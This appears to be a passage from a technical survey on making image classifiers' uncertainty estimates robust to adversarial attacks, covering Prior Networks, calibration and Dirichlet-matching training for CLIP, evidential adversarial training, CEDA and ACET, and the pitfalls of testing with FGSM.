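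The "reverse KL-divergence" in the title concerns ambiguous images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and the result depends on their order. Suppose half the labels for a certain shape are 4 and half are 9. In the order that earlier Prior Networks used, the target is a mixture of two sharp distributions, one for each digit. Training spreads the network's distribution out to cover both, which makes the shape look unfamiliar. In the reverse order, the parameters of the two distributions average to 51 for the 4, 51 for the 9 and 1 for each other digit. These still total 110, so the network can show that a shape is ambiguous without treating it like an attacked image.

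Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network on targeted FGSM examples but tested it with an iterative attack designed to evade detection by switching the prediction to the second most likely class while leaving the uncertainty unchanged. They scored how well the attack both fooled the network and escaped detection, with 0.5 being the worst result for the defender. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached only 0.25 against the Prior Network after 1,000 iterations. It reached 0.5 against an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and versions of both with dropout. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Training a network to be uncertain on one-step examples can therefore help it resist a stronger attack, although the attacker still makes progress with enough computation.

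Tomani and Buettner train the network to match its confidence to its accuracy on FGSM examples. For each training batch, they make examples with a random ε between 0 and 0.45 and sort them into ten bins by the network's confidence. An extra loss term moves the confidence on each example towards the accuracy of its bin. If the network is 95% confident on a bin of 20 examples but gets six right, the target confidence is 30%. The network doesn't have to learn the correct class of these examples, since their labels are used only to measure its accuracy.

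This method had a calibration error of 0.082 on the altered digits, compared with 0.102 for an evidential network and 0.242 for the deep ensemble. None of the nine test alterations appeared in training, so the benefit was not limited to FGSM. But a well-calibrated model can still have near-chance accuracy, as Louizos and Welling's digit model did.

Some newer methods train a model to be as uncertain about an attacked image as it is about the clean one. Lu and colleagues used this approach to retrain CLIP, whose uncertainty often fell under attack. They trained only the part that processes images, using PGD examples. One term of their loss trains the model to label the attacked image correctly. The other converts the similarities between the image and each class description into Dirichlet parameters, and penalises differences between the distributions for the clean and attacked images. If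 CLIP gives a clean photograph of a wolf some probability of being a dog, it should give the attacked photograph a similar probability.

The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks, here with a limit of 1/255 per value.

| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.45% | 0.51% |
| Correct label only | 43.83% | 28.74% |
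| Correct label, and matching class probabilities | 45.05% | 28.80% |
| Correct label, and matching Dirichlet distributions | 54.17% | 30.58% |

Another table in the paper gives 5.58% for the original CLIP under AutoAttack, but the improvement is large either way. Matching the class probabilities alone did little, perhaps because they leave out the total evidence. Matching the whole distribution recovered about half of the clean accuracy that label-only training had lost. Lu and colleagues also report a lower calibration error under attack than earlier methods achieved.

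Copying the clean prediction helps less when that prediction is poor. On satellite images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.26% with the full method and 11.42% with label-only training. Lu and colleagues explain that satellite images are very different from the photographs CLIP originally learned from, so its clean predictions contain less reliable structure to preserve.

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) apply the same principle to evidential networks. Their evidential adversarial training fits the labels of clean images and penalises changes in the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters under attack. They make the training examples with a version of PGD that searches for the largest change in these logarithms, whether or not the label changes. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, the total evidence changes by at most about 11%, and each class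 probability by at most a factor of 1.22. A class with a probability of 0.60 would then stay between 0.49 and 0.73.

They used a measure called AUGRC to test whether uncertainty could identify the predictions to reject. AUGRC is the share of all images that the model accepts and gets wrong, averaged over rejection thresholds, so lower is better. Each CIFAR-10 figure below is the mean of the results on clean images and under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255.

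| Method | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 68.05% | 7.85 |
| IKL-AT, a recent method that matches clean and attacked predictions | 69.90% | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP, which matches predictions and also perturbs the weights during training | 70.29% | 7.68 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.84% | 6.52 |

IKL-AT was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training but had a slightly worse AUGRC, so better resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee more useful confidence scores. Fewer errors don't fully explain the improvement from evidential training. With basic image augmentation, its accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly below that of TRADES-AWP (55.38% against 55.85%), but its AUGRC, where lower is better, was 10.70 against 11.26. Much of the gain depended on perturbing the weights, which the evidential method also does. In a test with a different augmentation,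 removing this step reduced its accuracy from 71.51% to 68.46% and raised its AUGRC from 6.67 to 8.21.

Neither CLIP's new training nor the evidential method requires lower confidence on an attacked image than on the clean one, so both suit a test of recognition. A Prior Network, which learns to be much less confident on attacked images, suits a system that should flag them.

### No class at all

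Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise. Their first method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of each training batch with noise images. The loss on these images is the logarithm of the largest class probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally likely.

A network could learn to be less confident on the noise images it has seen and remain confident on others nearby. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) therefore uses PGD to find the image with the highest confidence within 0.3 per pixel of each noise image, and lowers the confidence on that image instead of on the original noise image. Neither method trains on attacked digits. The table gives the average confidence of the digit networks trained with these methods.

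| Group | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| Noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise changed by PGD to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| Digits attacked with PGD | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.854 |

ACET lowered confidence on noise to the minimum possible and hardly changed confidence on clean digits. Confidence fell less on images of clothing, and less still on letters, which look more like digits. On attacked digits, average confidence was still 85.4%. The AUROC for separating attacked digits from clean ones by confidence rose from 0.358 to 0.692, which means that a clean digit received higher confidence than an attacked one more often than not.

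ACET reduced average confidence on attacked images from 1.000 to 0.369 for the network trained on house numbers. For the CIFAR-10 network, it reduced confidence to 0.633, but the AUROC was only 0.512, about the same as guessing. CEDA left confidence at 0.995 or above on both datasets. Hein and colleagues describe ACET's effect on attacked images as partly unexpected, because those images are close to the originals and the training only targets noise far from the data.

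The table doesn't give ACET's confidence on FGSM examples because the attacks were iterative. CEDA's confidence was 0.100 on pure noise but 0.987 on attacked images, so low confidence on noise is weak evidence of low confidence on attacked images. This training also doesn't remove the high confidence that the ReLU theorem predicts for inputs scaled up far enough.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains the model to meet the rejection standard by applying the no-class target to attacked images. Grabinski and colleagues describe its targets as equal probabilities for every class on attacked images and full probability on the correct class for clean ones.

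### When FGSM stops being a fair test

A network trained on FGSM examples can appear robust when it has learned to handle only the images that FGSM produces. In catastrophic overfitting, its accuracy on one-step examples stays high while its accuracy under iterative attacks collapses. FGSM produces a single point for each image, so training can make the network classify that point correctly and still leave errors between it and the clean image.

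Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 2 for the correct class on a clean image. As the image moves in the FGSM direction, the logit falls to −1 at a step of 0.05 and then rises to 3 at 0.1. If training and testing both use ε = 0.1, FGSM misses the error, and the network classifies the perturbed image correctly with 95% confidence. An iterative attack with steps of 0.01 follows the falling logit and stops near 0.05, where the network is 73% confident in the wrong class. Testing a range of smaller FGSM steps would also find this error, but in a real network the error may lie in another direction.

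The 2014 results show a mild sign of a related problem. Although a network's own gradient normally gives the stronger attack, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the examples made with its own gradient and 19.6% of those made with the original network's. The difference is only about 170 images in 10,000, but it suggests that the trained network's gradient had become less reliable for finding its errors. Kurakin and colleagues later found leaked labels in the same kind of network, which suggests the same thing.

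One-step training doesn't always fail like this. Grabinski and colleagues cite earlier work that overcame weaknesses of FGSM training by changing how a network shrinks its feature maps. On ImageNet, however, the only network they tested that was trained on single-step attacks was less accurate than those trained on multi-step attacks, on both clean and attacked images.

Even without a collapse, FGSM examples test something different in a network that has trained on them. An ordinary network has trained on similar images but not on the FGSM perturbation, while a Prior Network trained on FGSM has trained on both. Low confidence from the Prior Network may therefore only show that it has learned its training target. A fairer set of attacked images for such a network would come from an iterative attack with random starting points and several perturbation limits, along with a gradient-free attack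 such as Square Attack. Matched noise is still useful as a control.
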